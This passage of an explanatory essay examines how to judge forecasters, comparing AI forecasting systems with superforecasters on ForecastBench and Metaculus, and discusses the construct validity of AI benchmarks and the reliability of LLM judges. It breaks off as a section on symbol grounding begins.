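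Some people try to change the outcome by changing the forecast. The Times of Israel's *As polls show deadlock, betting markets strongly favor Eisenkot to replace Netanyahu* describes a study of 1.2 million transactions by Moran Ofir, Joshua Mitts and Dan Zimmermann. One account held 18% of all the money backing Netanyahu on Polymarket. Two new accounts bet $3,200 on the politician Ofer Winter becoming prime minister, which briefly put him ahead of an established rival. Ofir thinks that some large bettors want to influence voters rather than make a profit. If so, a proper scoring rule won't keep them honest, because they care about something other than their score.

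A good forecasting record can also come from inside information rather than good judgement. Globes describes an anonymous Polymarket account that bet correctly on the dates when Israel's June 2025 attack on Iran would start and end, and reportedly made more than $150,000. Prosecutors later charged two people over the suspected use of classified information for bets on Polymarket, though nobody has officially confirmed that they ran this account. Bets based on inside information make a market's prices more accurate, but they don't show that the bettor has any skill at forecasting.

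### When the outcome is decades away

Tetlock's remedy for vague predictions is to set a measure and a deadline, then wait for the result. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, points out that this doesn't work well for a prediction that everyone will die, because nobody would be left to check it if it came true.

Disasters that are less final are also hard to score if they are rare. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% a year and another puts it at 0.1%. The difference matters a great deal to anyone deciding how much to spend on prevention. But ten years without the catastrophe would be only about 1.09 times as likely if the lower figure were right than if the higher one were, so that record would be very weak evidence for the lower figure.

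It helps to ask about smaller events that might happen sooner. Harford describes a project involving Tetlock, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, which collects forecasts of harm from AI. At the low end, AI would kill a thousand people or cost £1 billion, and at the high end it would kill a tenth of humanity. People can observe the smaller losses, but like any proxy, these help only if somebody knows how they relate to the larger ones. Seismologists can use small earthquakes to estimate how often large ones will happen because they have records of both, but nobody has a record of AI disasters on the largest scale.

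*Long range subjective probability* recommends that long-range political questions ask about things that change slowly, such as national borders, the spread of nuclear weapons and countries' rankings by wealth. Nobody could be expected to name the American president 25 years ahead, so failing to do so would not show poor judgement. A question can also be too easy to test judgement. For example, it took no special insight to see that Pakistan was more likely than Iceland to build a nuclear bomb.

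### Checking forecasts against each other

A forecaster's answers can be tested for consistency with one another before the outcome is known. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2024) gives the example of an AI that puts the Democrats' and the Republicans' chances of winning a presidential election at 60% each. If the AI were willing to bet at those odds, a trader could sell it a $1 contract on each party for 60 cents. The trader would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1, making at least 20 cents whoever won.

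Paleka and colleagues built a system that generates questions, derives logically related ones, and collects a model's forecasts on all of them. It then measures inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against those forecasts. The researchers also scored the models on questions with known outcomes and found that more consistent models tended to have better Brier scores.

An inconsistent forecaster is certain to have made a mistake somewhere. If one of the two parties must win, the AI's average Brier score on the two questions will be (0.4² + 0.6²)/2 = 0.26, whichever party wins. Saying 50% for both would have scored 0.25, so the AI could have done better without knowing anything about the election.

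Passing the check proves much less. A forecaster who gives the Democrats a 90% chance and the Republicans 10% is consistent, and so is one who gives the opposite figures. One will score 0.01 and the other 0.81, which is far worse than the inconsistent AI's score.

The link that Paleka and colleagues found between consistency and accuracy could also weaken if developers start to aim for consistency. Dividing both of the AI's forecasts by 1.2 would make them add up to 100% and improve its score from 0.26 to 0.25, but the AI would be no better at telling which party would win.

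## What do forecasting contests show about AI systems?

Several contests now score AI systems on questions whose answers nobody knows yet, and the best systems forecast about as well as the best people. These systems therefore have the kind of checked record that the claim about trust requires. It's harder to tell how much of their success comes from judging events rather than reading other people's forecasts.

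### A comparison with superforecasters

ForecastBench compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. By 2026, each round had 500 questions. Half were *dataset questions*, like the one about protests in Niger, which software generates from databases. The other half were *market questions* from Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup.

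In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41. This means that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck would produce a gap at least this large, in the same direction, 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for systems from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

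These figures are all consistent with equal accuracy but don't prove it, since in a contest with only ten questions, almost any two forecasters would be indistinguishable. The institute warns that the results may change as more questions are resolved, and says they fit parity better than AI superiority.

The comparison between superforecasters and AI systems is indirect, because 39 superforecasters made their forecasts once, in July 2024, and most of the AI systems have answered different questions since. ForecastBench tries to correct for this by adjusting scores for question difficulty. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) explains from the test's published code that for market questions, the software subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's (lower is better). On the 57 market questions that have settled, the superforecasters scored 0.083 and the market scored 0.100, so the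 superforecasters' adjusted score is −0.017. An AI system that scored 0.070 on easier questions, where the market scored 0.060, would have a better raw score than the superforecasters but a worse adjusted score of +0.010.

The adjustment assumes that the market was as hard to beat in 2024 as it is now. If prices have become more accurate since then, perhaps because of AI traders, the market was easier to beat in 2024 and the adjustment overstates the superforecasters' performance. The institute acknowledges that the extrapolation becomes less reliable with time. It has announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, which should allow a more direct comparison.

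ForecastBench publishes its results on an index where a perfect forecaster gets 100 and one who always answers 50% gets 50. Figures from different dates aren't comparable. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts hadn't changed. As Dominus explains, the scale depends on how hard the whole pool of market questions is, and the pool had become harder. Cassi's system scored 76.6 in August, one point above the superforecasters.

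AI systems caught up earlier on dataset questions, in May. By July, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only these questions. The institute thinks language models may have an advantage here because answering the questions largely means looking up data and working out base rates. Early rankings can also reverse. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on this leaderboard in March, but only one still did in April.

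### Objections from a company that sells human forecasts

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions to governments, charities and companies, so it could lose business if its clients decided that AI was just as good. But some of its criticisms are strong.

In July, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that ForecastBench's 2024 superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers, and the company cites randomised trials in which teams beat individuals. It also believes that ForecastBench had about eight forecasters per question, while even its own most basic jobs typically use 16 or more. So an AI system that matches ForecastBench's superforecasters may still forecast less accurately than the team a client would hire.

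The company also complains that some market questions are really dataset questions, such as the one about Messi and another about whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, since sports and climate databases can settle both. This objection is weaker, because a database can settle who scored more goals only afterwards. Past records do, however, help an AI that can search them quickly.

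Another problem is that when many AI systems enter, one may pass the superforecasters by chance. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a survey respondent who expected this to happen eventually. If 20 systems each had an independent 5% chance of passing the superforecasters, the probability that at least one would do so is 64%. Several companies' systems are close to the superforecasters, which is some evidence against luck, but their results aren't independent. If the superforecasters were unlucky with their questions in 2024, every AI system now looks better against them than it should.

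### Contests with fresh human forecasts

Metaculus avoids the problem of an old human baseline in its FutureEval tournaments by having ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions as the AI systems, or "bots". The professionals' forecasts stay hidden so the bots can't copy them. Metaculus compares the professionals with a team of the ten best bots. It picks the team by the bots' results on other questions, to avoid choosing bots that merely got lucky on the questions used for the comparison.

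For a yes/no question, the bot team's score is 100 × ln(*b*/*p*), where *b* and *p* are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to what actually happened. A negative score means that the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the average score for each season, and the last column translates it into a probability:

| Season | Bot team's average score per question | Bots' equivalent probability if the professionals gave 70% |
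|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 62.5% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 64.0% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 58.6% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |

The professionals' lead in summer 2026 had a p-value of 0.935, so if the teams were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least that large most of the time. The teams may not have been exactly equal, because the p-value implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way. A real difference of six points would be like the bots giving 66% or 74% to an outcome when the professionals gave 70%.

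In its July article, Good Judgment still described Metaculus's professionals as leading "by a large margin". That was fair for the seasons up to mid-2025, but not for the two in 2026.

The best individual people are still very hard to beat. In the summer, four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. The choice of bot also matters a lot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so a company that picks an AI forecaster carelessly could get much worse forecasts than it would from a professional.

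AI systems did even better in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and machines. *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, an AFP report in Hürriyet Daily News, says that two AI models took the top two places in early September 2026. According to Hindustan Times, no AI had won before, people came third and fourth, and another AI came fifth.

The Cup result is consistent with the professionals' narrow lead in FutureEval. The Cup had hundreds of entrants, and winning against that many usually takes luck as well as skill. FutureEval compares the average scores of two teams, and Metaculus doesn't choose either team based on its results on the questions they share. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a writer who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, describes recent tournament successes as more like exhibition results than strict head-to-head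 competitions. It also mentions that top human forecasters already use AI for research, so some human contestants may have had help from the kind of system they were competing against.

### Do the systems judge the world or repeat the market?

ForecastBench gives entrants the market's forecast along with each market question. The forecast is ten days old by the time answers are due, but it is still good evidence, so a system could submit it unchanged and get a respectable score without knowing anything about the subject.

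Dominus calculated what that score would be and called it the copier line. In August 2026 it was 70.9 on the index, and 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries scored at or below it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters scored about five points above it.

Dominus also tested 527 sets of forecasts and found that 442 were significantly worse than the market price. None was significantly better once the analysis allowed for the number of tests, since a few out of hundreds will seem to beat the price by luck. For 90 of the entries, the true difference from the market could plausibly have been zero. Chance alone would make about two of these look clearly better than the market, and two did: Cassi's system and the superforecasters.

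The test scores entrants against the price on the day the forecasts were due. Dominus says they were compared with the price they were shown, which makes them sound worse than they were. The later price was more accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.077 compared with 0.084 for the price in the prompt. Some of the 442 may therefore have equalled or beaten the price they saw.

Dominus still takes Cassi's system and the superforecasters seriously, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. Tested on their own, they have p-values of 0.004 and 0.017, respectively. Testing the superforecasters separately is reasonable, because they were ForecastBench's human comparison from the start. The case for testing Cassi's system separately is less convincing, because the institute singled it out for its high ranking, which came from much of the same data.

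The clearest evidence that the price matters comes from ForecastBench's own baseline models, which lack the tools that other entrants use. ForecastBench gave them the same questions with and without the price. Their median index was 51.5 without it, hardly better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. The higher score is still below the copier line, so they would have done better to copy the price unchanged. Systems that can search the news might do much better than these models when no price is given, but Dominus had no such comparison for them.

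The superforecasters also saw the market price for all 90 of their market questions. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." So the price alone doesn't explain how AI caught up with them. But on these questions, AI has matched them only at improving a forecast that someone else had already made.

Some AI systems' forecasts have stayed close to market prices. According to figures from ForecastBench's managers, quoted by Good Judgment, the forecasts of GPT-4.5, an old OpenAI model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. In Dominus's data, one of the top 30 entries was within half a percentage point of the market price 67% of the time.

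A close match between forecasts and market prices doesn't prove copying, though. Half of the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. If a market gives a minor candidate a 1% chance of winning an election, a system that has only read the polls will probably give a similar forecast. Dominus also notes that outside entrants don't publish their prompts, so nobody else can tell whether they used the price they were given, looked up a newer one or reached the same number independently.

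AI systems sometimes cite the market when explaining their forecasts. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system forecast the US central bank's interest-rate decisions about as well as the market did. In its rationale for the April 2026 meeting, the system wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Good Judgment contrasts this with its superforecasters, who were 100% sure of a rate cut in September 2025 when the market was only a little over 90% sure. The cut happened, but this is a single example chosen by Good Judgment, which sells the superforecasters' forecasts.

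A better test for copying, described earlier, is to combine a forecaster's predictions with the market price. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports this test on an AI system in heavily traded markets. The price was slightly more accurate than the AI, but a weighted average of the two was more accurate than either. The AI received about a third of the weight, so a market price of 60% and an AI forecast of 90% would combine to about 70%. The AI must therefore have added something that traders had missed or weighed badly.

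The computer scientist Kevin Murphy (2026) reported less encouraging results for market questions in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*. He gave the crowd's forecast to a new system and three leading ones, and none did significantly better than a baseline that just repeated it. But there were only 200 such questions, so the new system's lead of 2.3 index points could be a real improvement that was too small to detect.

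Dataset questions have no market price to copy. On these questions, Murphy's system scored 4.5 points better than a baseline that used historical base rates, a difference very unlikely to be due to luck. This was a backtest, and an audit found information from after the forecast date in about 1.5% of the search results the system used, so the true advantage may be a little smaller. The result is still better evidence of independent forecasting than a high score on questions with a market price.

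Betting is another test, because a trader who agrees with the market price has no reason to expect a profit. Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch's AI bets where its forecast differs from the market price, and that its $100,000 portfolio on Kalshi had grown by 6% since June. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. These cases show that AI-assisted traders can make money, but those who lose money rarely make the news. A trader can also profit by reacting to news a few minutes before everyone else, which requires less foresight than predicting it.

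A market price is a kind of testimony, and a forecaster would be foolish to ignore it, but it is a mistake to count it twice. If a market gives a merger a 70% chance and an AI system given that price also forecasts 70%, a client may think that two forecasters agree, when the second forecast is largely a copy of the first.

This could become harder to avoid as AI systems do more of the trading. Preseen's co-founder Veniamin Veselovsky told AFP that AI systems will soon dominate consumer prediction markets. An AI that uses the market price would then be relying mostly on the forecasts of other AIs, many of them perhaps built on the same few models and reading the same articles. Their shared mistakes would still come to light when the outcomes were known, but only after people had relied on the forecasts.

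### Which questions does the record cover?

The contests give people good reason to rely on a leading AI forecaster about as much as on a very good human one, for questions that will have clear answers within a few weeks or months. If a system has a good record when it can see market prices, it's reasonable to rely on it when it can see them, even if it can't forecast well without them.

The same record is weaker support for using an AI system on questions that have no prediction market. For example, a manufacturer that wants to know whether a small supplier will go bankrupt next spring won't find a market on the question. FutureEval is a better guide to such cases than ForecastBench's market questions, because its bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. But those bots may still find public forecasts on similar questions, and the supplier's finances may not be public.

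A track record also applies to a particular system. AI forecasters vary too much to trust or distrust as a group, since some bots nearly equalled the professionals and many others weakened the team of 274. Developers also keep changing their systems. The improvement since 2025 suggests that an update will usually help, but each new version starts without a record of its own.

Long-range forecasts remain mostly untested. ForecastBench includes questions up to ten years ahead, but Good Judgment points out that most of those settled so far are short-range. The questions in FutureEval's spring season all settled between January and May. A system that forecasts very well three months ahead may have learned to recognise when things will stay roughly as they are, a skill that is less useful over ten years.

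The contests also mostly leave out conditional questions, such as what will happen to crime if a city hires more police. Astral Codex Ten reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year ago and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. In November 2026, the institute's experts thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on these questions, and they were working on a better test.

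## Do AI benchmarks measure what they claim to measure?

Forecasting contests compare an AI system's answers with later events, but most other tests of AI compare them with an answer key. A *benchmark* is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers cite benchmark scores as evidence that a model can reason, write code or refuse dangerous requests, and each of those claims goes beyond what the score measures.

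GSM8K, a popular benchmark, consists of school mathematics problems. For example, a model might have to work out how many rolls a baker has left after making 12 trays of 8 and selling three quarters of them. It scores a point if its final number is 24. A score of 95% means only that the model gave the expected number for 95% of the problems, but people cite such scores as evidence of mathematical reasoning, or of reasoning in general.

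### From a score to an ability

Nobody can measure reasoning directly, as they can height. Psychologists have the same problem with intelligence and personality, and they call such a property a *construct*. A test has *construct validity* to the degree that it measures the property it is said to measure. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes a 1955 paper by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote that a test needs construct validation whenever people interpret it as a measure of a quality that isn't "operationally defined". If "GSM8K ability" meant only the ability to score well on GSM8K, there would be nothing to validate. Once people call it reasoning, they need evidence that GSM8K measures reasoning.

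A shop scale is traceable to the kilogram, but there is no standard kilogram of reasoning. The case for GSM8K therefore has to go step by step:

1. The score is right. The answer key has no errors, and the model doesn't lose points over the format of its answers.
2. The model worked out the answers and didn't remember them from its training text.
3. The problems are a fair sample of school mathematics problems.
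4. Success depends on reasoning, and not mainly on something else the problems require, such as arithmetic.
5. A model that reasons well about bakers and rolls also reasons well about other things.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) judged GSM8K generally valid as a test of school mathematics. The second step is doubtful for some models, because they did significantly worse on a new set of similar problems. ForecastBench avoids this difficulty by asking about events that haven't happened yet. On the fourth step, GSM8K's creators gave their own model a calculator so that arithmetic slips wouldn't look like bad reasoning, but they didn't build one into the benchmark. The fifth step has the least support.

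The score must also come from the model that people will use. Branford and Kraft quote Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the results for Meta's Llama 4 "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to test such claims with several tests at once. *Convergent* evidence means that tests of the same ability give similar results, even if they work differently. *Discriminant* evidence means that tests of different abilities agree less. Suppose many models take tests in mathematics and history, each in a multiple-choice version and a written one. A correlation of 1 means that two tests rank the models in the same order, and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. The results might look like either of these invented columns:

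| Tests compared | If they measure the subject | If they measure skill at the format |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice mathematics and written mathematics | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Multiple-choice mathematics and multiple-choice history | 0.3 | 0.8 |

In the last column, a model's mathematics score mostly shows how well it handles multiple-choice questions.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published up to 2024. A keyword search left 2,189. An AI model, GPT-4o mini, screened these and kept 522. From those, 29 experts selected 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The experts then recorded how each paper defined the ability it meant to test, chose the tasks, scored the answers and supported its claims.

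| What the paper did | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) were contested, such as that of "harmlessness", and only about 41% of the papers had a definition that most people in the field would accept. The lack of statistics matters because many gaps between models are small. On a benchmark of 200 questions, a score of 80% has a margin of error of more than five percentage points, so a two-point lead could easily be luck.

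Bean and colleagues give benchmark developers eight recommendations: define the ability being measured, keep other abilities from affecting the score, choose a representative sample of tasks, explain the limits of any reused data, check whether models have already seen the questions, use statistics to compare models, analyse the errors, and justify the claim that the benchmark measures the ability. An unrepresentative sample can be easy to miss. For example, AIME, an American mathematics exam, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score therefore wouldn't predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

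Two experts who independently reviewed 46 of the papers agreed only moderately. The review also leaves out benchmarks that AI companies released without going through a conference. More importantly, it covers what the papers reported, and a benchmark can work well even if its paper gives no evidence that it does. The lack of evidence therefore doesn't establish that many benchmarks are "largely useless", as Branford and Kraft claim it does.

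### Looking for the abilities behind the scores

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to work backwards from scores to abilities. The data covered 4,395 openly available models and 19 multiple-choice tasks from a benchmark called BIG-Bench Hard, such as detecting sarcasm or keeping track of objects as people swap them. The standard method, *factor analysis*, treats each score as a weighted sum of a few hidden abilities:

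score = (weight 1 × ability 1) + (weight 2 × ability 2) + … + error

When Kearns applied it, a single factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. It might look like general intelligence, but it also rose with the size of the model, measured by its number of parameters. Kearns therefore proposed a *structured capabilities model*, in which each ability depends partly on size:

ability = weight × log(size) + a part that size doesn't explain

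It also links abilities to scores with an S-shaped curve, because even a model with no ability gets some multiple-choice questions right by guessing, and no model can score above 100%. This version found three main factors, which account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Judging by the tasks involved, they are roughly simple counting and parsing, understanding meaning, and following many steps.

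Kearns concludes that model size created the illusion of a single large factor. But Kearns also tried the S-shaped curve without the size term and got almost the same three factors (41%, 37% and 14%). So the curve seems to have split up the large factor, with little effect from the size term.

A better test is whether the estimated abilities predict new results. For each of the 19 tasks, Kearns estimated the abilities from the other 18, fitted a prediction to the lower four-fifths of the task's scores, and used it to predict the top fifth. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for the leading existing method. This difference wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single task. Kearns has shown a way to quantify construct validity, but it's too early to say that it works better than the existing method.

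Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied Campbell and Fiske's idea more directly. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and dropped eight, four because the models' scores barely differed and four because formatting problems distorted the rankings. They then grouped the remaining benchmarks by the ability or property each was supposed to measure, and checked whether benchmarks in the same group ranked the models more similarly than benchmarks in different groups did.

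Benchmarks for reasoning and benchmarks for knowledge often agreed with each other as well as they agreed among themselves. Desai and colleagues confirmed this with individual questions, using a standard formula from educational testing:

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

For each pair of benchmarks, they used the formula to predict answers they had held back, first representing each model's ability with one number and then with two separate ones. They measured accuracy by how often the formula gave a right answer a higher chance of being right than a wrong one. Using two numbers improved this figure by only 0.011, on a scale from 0 to 1, for pairs of reasoning and knowledge benchmarks. It improved the figure by 0.062 when tests of whether models refuse harmful requests were paired with tests of whether they wrongly refuse harmless ones.

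This doesn't prove that knowledge and reasoning are the same in AI. Among children aged 4 to 14, shoe size and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age. Similarly, knowledge and reasoning scores may rise together because stronger models are better at both, and Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't remove the effect of general ability. Their result still means that a high score on a "reasoning" benchmark is weak evidence of reasoning in particular.

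Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same property often disagreed, perhaps because the tests are bad or because a word like "bias" covers several things. BBQ, a bias benchmark, includes questions like "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?" The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy scores ranked models more like reasoning benchmarks did than like other bias benchmarks did. Their average correlation with reasoning benchmarks was higher by 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23).

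The scoring method also affected the rankings. Benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal tended to rank models similarly when a language model did the scoring. Sharing this scoring method predicted agreement between benchmarks better than sharing a subject did.

### When the marker is a language model

A program can mark multiple-choice questions, but not essays or medical advice. Developers often use a large language model (LLM), called an *LLM judge*, to mark these. The judge gets the question, the answer, marking instructions and sometimes a correct answer for comparison. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 17.1% of benchmarks used an LLM judge for at least some of the marking, and 13.0% used human raters.

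The usual reason for trusting these judges is that they agree with people. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two markers each pass 80% of answers, they would agree on 68% of answers by chance, so agreeing on 90% gives a kappa of 0.69. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) reports an average kappa of 0.80 between human raters, and 0.78 to 0.82 for the LLM judges it classed as human-like.

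Agreement can be much worse on other tasks. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored a chatbot's answers to students' questions about policies on a scale from 0 to 2. Its average score for correctness was 1.44, compared with 1.24 from human raters, and kappa was only 0.14. Averages can also be almost identical when there are many disagreements about individual answers. For faithfulness to the documents the chatbot had retrieved, the averages were 1.67 and 1.63, but kappa was still only 0.40.

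High agreement between an LLM judge and human raters is convergent evidence that the judge can stand in for those raters on that kind of answer. It doesn't show that the raters are right, or even that they agree with each other. In the data for Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues' *No Free Labels* (2026), one person marked an old model's answer in a conversation about pension plans as correct, while two others weren't sure. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) found in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that some studies also compare judges with people who did a different task. For one set of news summaries, people had rated fluency from 1 to 5 while looking at five summaries together. Later studies asked LLM judges to rate single summaries from 1 to 3 or from 1 to 100, sometimes with a different definition of fluency.

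*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) points out that unreliable human marks can even make an LLM judge look better. Suppose two people mark answers as right or wrong, each is correct 75% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree on 62.5% of the answers. An LLM judge with the same accuracy will agree with each of them just as often, so it will look as good as a person while getting a quarter of the marks wrong.

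A judge with no correct answer to compare against has to rely on its own knowledge. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that such judges tend to give wrong answers too much credit. In *Do Before You Judge* (2025), judges answered each question themselves and then used their own answer as the reference. This helped them spot mistakes when their own answer was right, but made their marking worse when it was wrong, because they could penalise correct answers that disagreed with it.

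Giving the judge a reference answer helps only if the reference is good. If a question asks for a US state beginning with M and the reference lists only Maine and Maryland, a judge that follows it closely will reject Montana. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) tested what happens when the reference is false.

Across 1,151 physics questions, judges given a false solution shifted their marks towards it, though they still mostly ranked better answers above worse ones. Gemini 3 Pro's rank correlation with human markers fell from 0.845 with no solution to 0.744 with a false one.

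Other judges instead ignored the reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told 13 judges to mark by the reference anyway. On one set of science questions with randomly swapped answers, GPT-4o's accuracy at following the reference fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. A judge that ignores the reference can mark answers wrongly when the reference is right and the judge's own knowledge is out of date, for example after an election. Lee and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of LLM judges, which seems too strong because GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3% on the same questions.

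Using several judges helps less than it might seem, because they may make the same errors. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* notes that averaging can't remove an error that all the judges share, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* cites research showing that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Researchers can instead have people mark a sample of the answers and use those marks to correct the judge's scores. But if the judge is no more accurate than the model it marks, this can at most halve the number of answers people need to mark.

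### A test on outcomes

A benchmark for breast-cancer screening could use old mammograms with known diagnoses. A Swedish trial instead followed about 106,000 women, randomly assigned to have their scans read either by radiologists using AI or by two radiologists without it. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in The Lancet in January 2026. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and didn't cause more false alarms.

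The AI group had 12% fewer *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening. But the difference wasn't statistically significant, so it could be due to chance.

The number of interval cancers is nevertheless a stronger check than the detection rate. Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never harm the patient, and finding more of them raises the detection rate without helping anyone. Suppose screening finds 74 of 100 cancers. If AI found another 30 harmless tumours but still missed the other 26 cancers, the detection rate would rise from 74% to 80% (104 out of 130), while the number of interval cancers would stay the same. That number falls only if screening catches cancers that would otherwise have appeared before the next appointment, and these are more likely to be dangerous.

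For every 100 cancers in the trial's group without AI, screening found about 74 and missed 26, which appeared before the next screening. In an AI group of the same size, it would have found about 95 and missed 23. So AI helped find about 21 more cancers, but only about three fewer appeared between screenings. Many of the other additional cancers may have been ones that the next screening would have caught, and finding those early could still help. Deaths from breast cancer would be an even better measure, but counting them would take many more years.

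### How far can benchmarks be trusted?

Benchmarks are much cheaper and faster than trials like this. Desai and colleagues needed about 1,050 hours on a high-end AI chip to study 53 models, while the Swedish researchers had to wait for cancers to appear. Anyone can also give the same public questions to every new model, but a trial with 106,000 women can't be repeated for every software update.

Scores on different tests also tend to rise together. Across Kearns's 19 tasks, the average correlation between two tasks was 0.64. When Kearns predicted a model's score on a hidden task from its scores on the other 18, the average squared error was 1.16 or 1.47, depending on the method, compared with 3.56 using only the model's size. A model's results on many benchmarks therefore help predict how it will do on a new one, and a company choosing a model for a new job can reasonably start with one that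 does well on most of them.

Kearns argues that many flawed benchmarks can together give a good estimate of an ability, because their errors average out. But averaging doesn't remove errors the benchmarks share, as with LLM judges, and all 19 of Kearns's tasks were multiple-choice.

Correlations also concern rankings, not absolute performance. If every benchmark overstated every model's performance at real work by 30 percentage points, the correlations between benchmarks would not change. Models that differ greatly are also easier to rank. The open models that Desai and colleagues tested ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, so their rankings are less useful for choosing between two leading models of similar strength.

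The defence is weakest for safety, where scores on benchmarks that are supposed to measure the same thing often don't rise together, and some rise with general capability instead. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ's accuracy score is often the only bias result companies report when they release a new model. If that score goes up, the new model may be less biased, or it may just be better at recognising when a text doesn't say, for example, whether Maria or John is strong.

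## Do a language model's words and internal states connect to the world?

A language model can correctly answer questions about bears without having encountered one. The question of referential grounding is whether its word "bear" refers to bears independently of what readers take it to mean, which is separate from whether its answers are right.

### Two arguments that text isn't enough

When Harnad described the *symbol grounding problem* in 1990, he was thinking of an older kind of AI, which followed rules for manipulating symbols. With the premises spelled out, the argument behind his Chinese–Chinese dictionary is roughly this:

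1. The program handles symbols purely by their shape.
2. Whatever it can look up about one symbol consists of more symbols.
3. Relations among symbols don't settle which things in the world they stand for.
4. So the symbols have meaning only for the people who read them.

Harnad thought engineers could solve the problem by connecting some symbols to sensory input. A neural network might learn to recognise horses and stripes from camera images, and the program could then define a zebra as a striped horse.

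The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar argument about language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They imagine two English speakers on separate desert islands who chat by telegraph through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict what one person will say to the other, and eventually it cuts the cable and starts answering in that person's place. It manages small talk, but then the other person reports an angry bear and asks how to fight it off with some sticks. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

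1. Learning what language means requires connecting expressions with what speakers use them to communicate, which is mostly about things outside language.
2. Text alone contains only the expressions.
3. Nobody can learn a connection from one end of it.
4. So a system that learns only from text can't learn what the text means.

The story's prediction about behaviour does not hold for today's chatbots. They give sensible advice about bears because they learned from a great deal of writing about bears, whereas the octopus had only two people's chat to learn from. But the argument doesn't depend on the advice being bad. Bender and Koller could reply that a model that gives excellent advice still has access only to words, not to the things they are connected to. Most of their critics instead dispute the second premise, arguing that text gives a model some connection to the world.

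### Causes and selection

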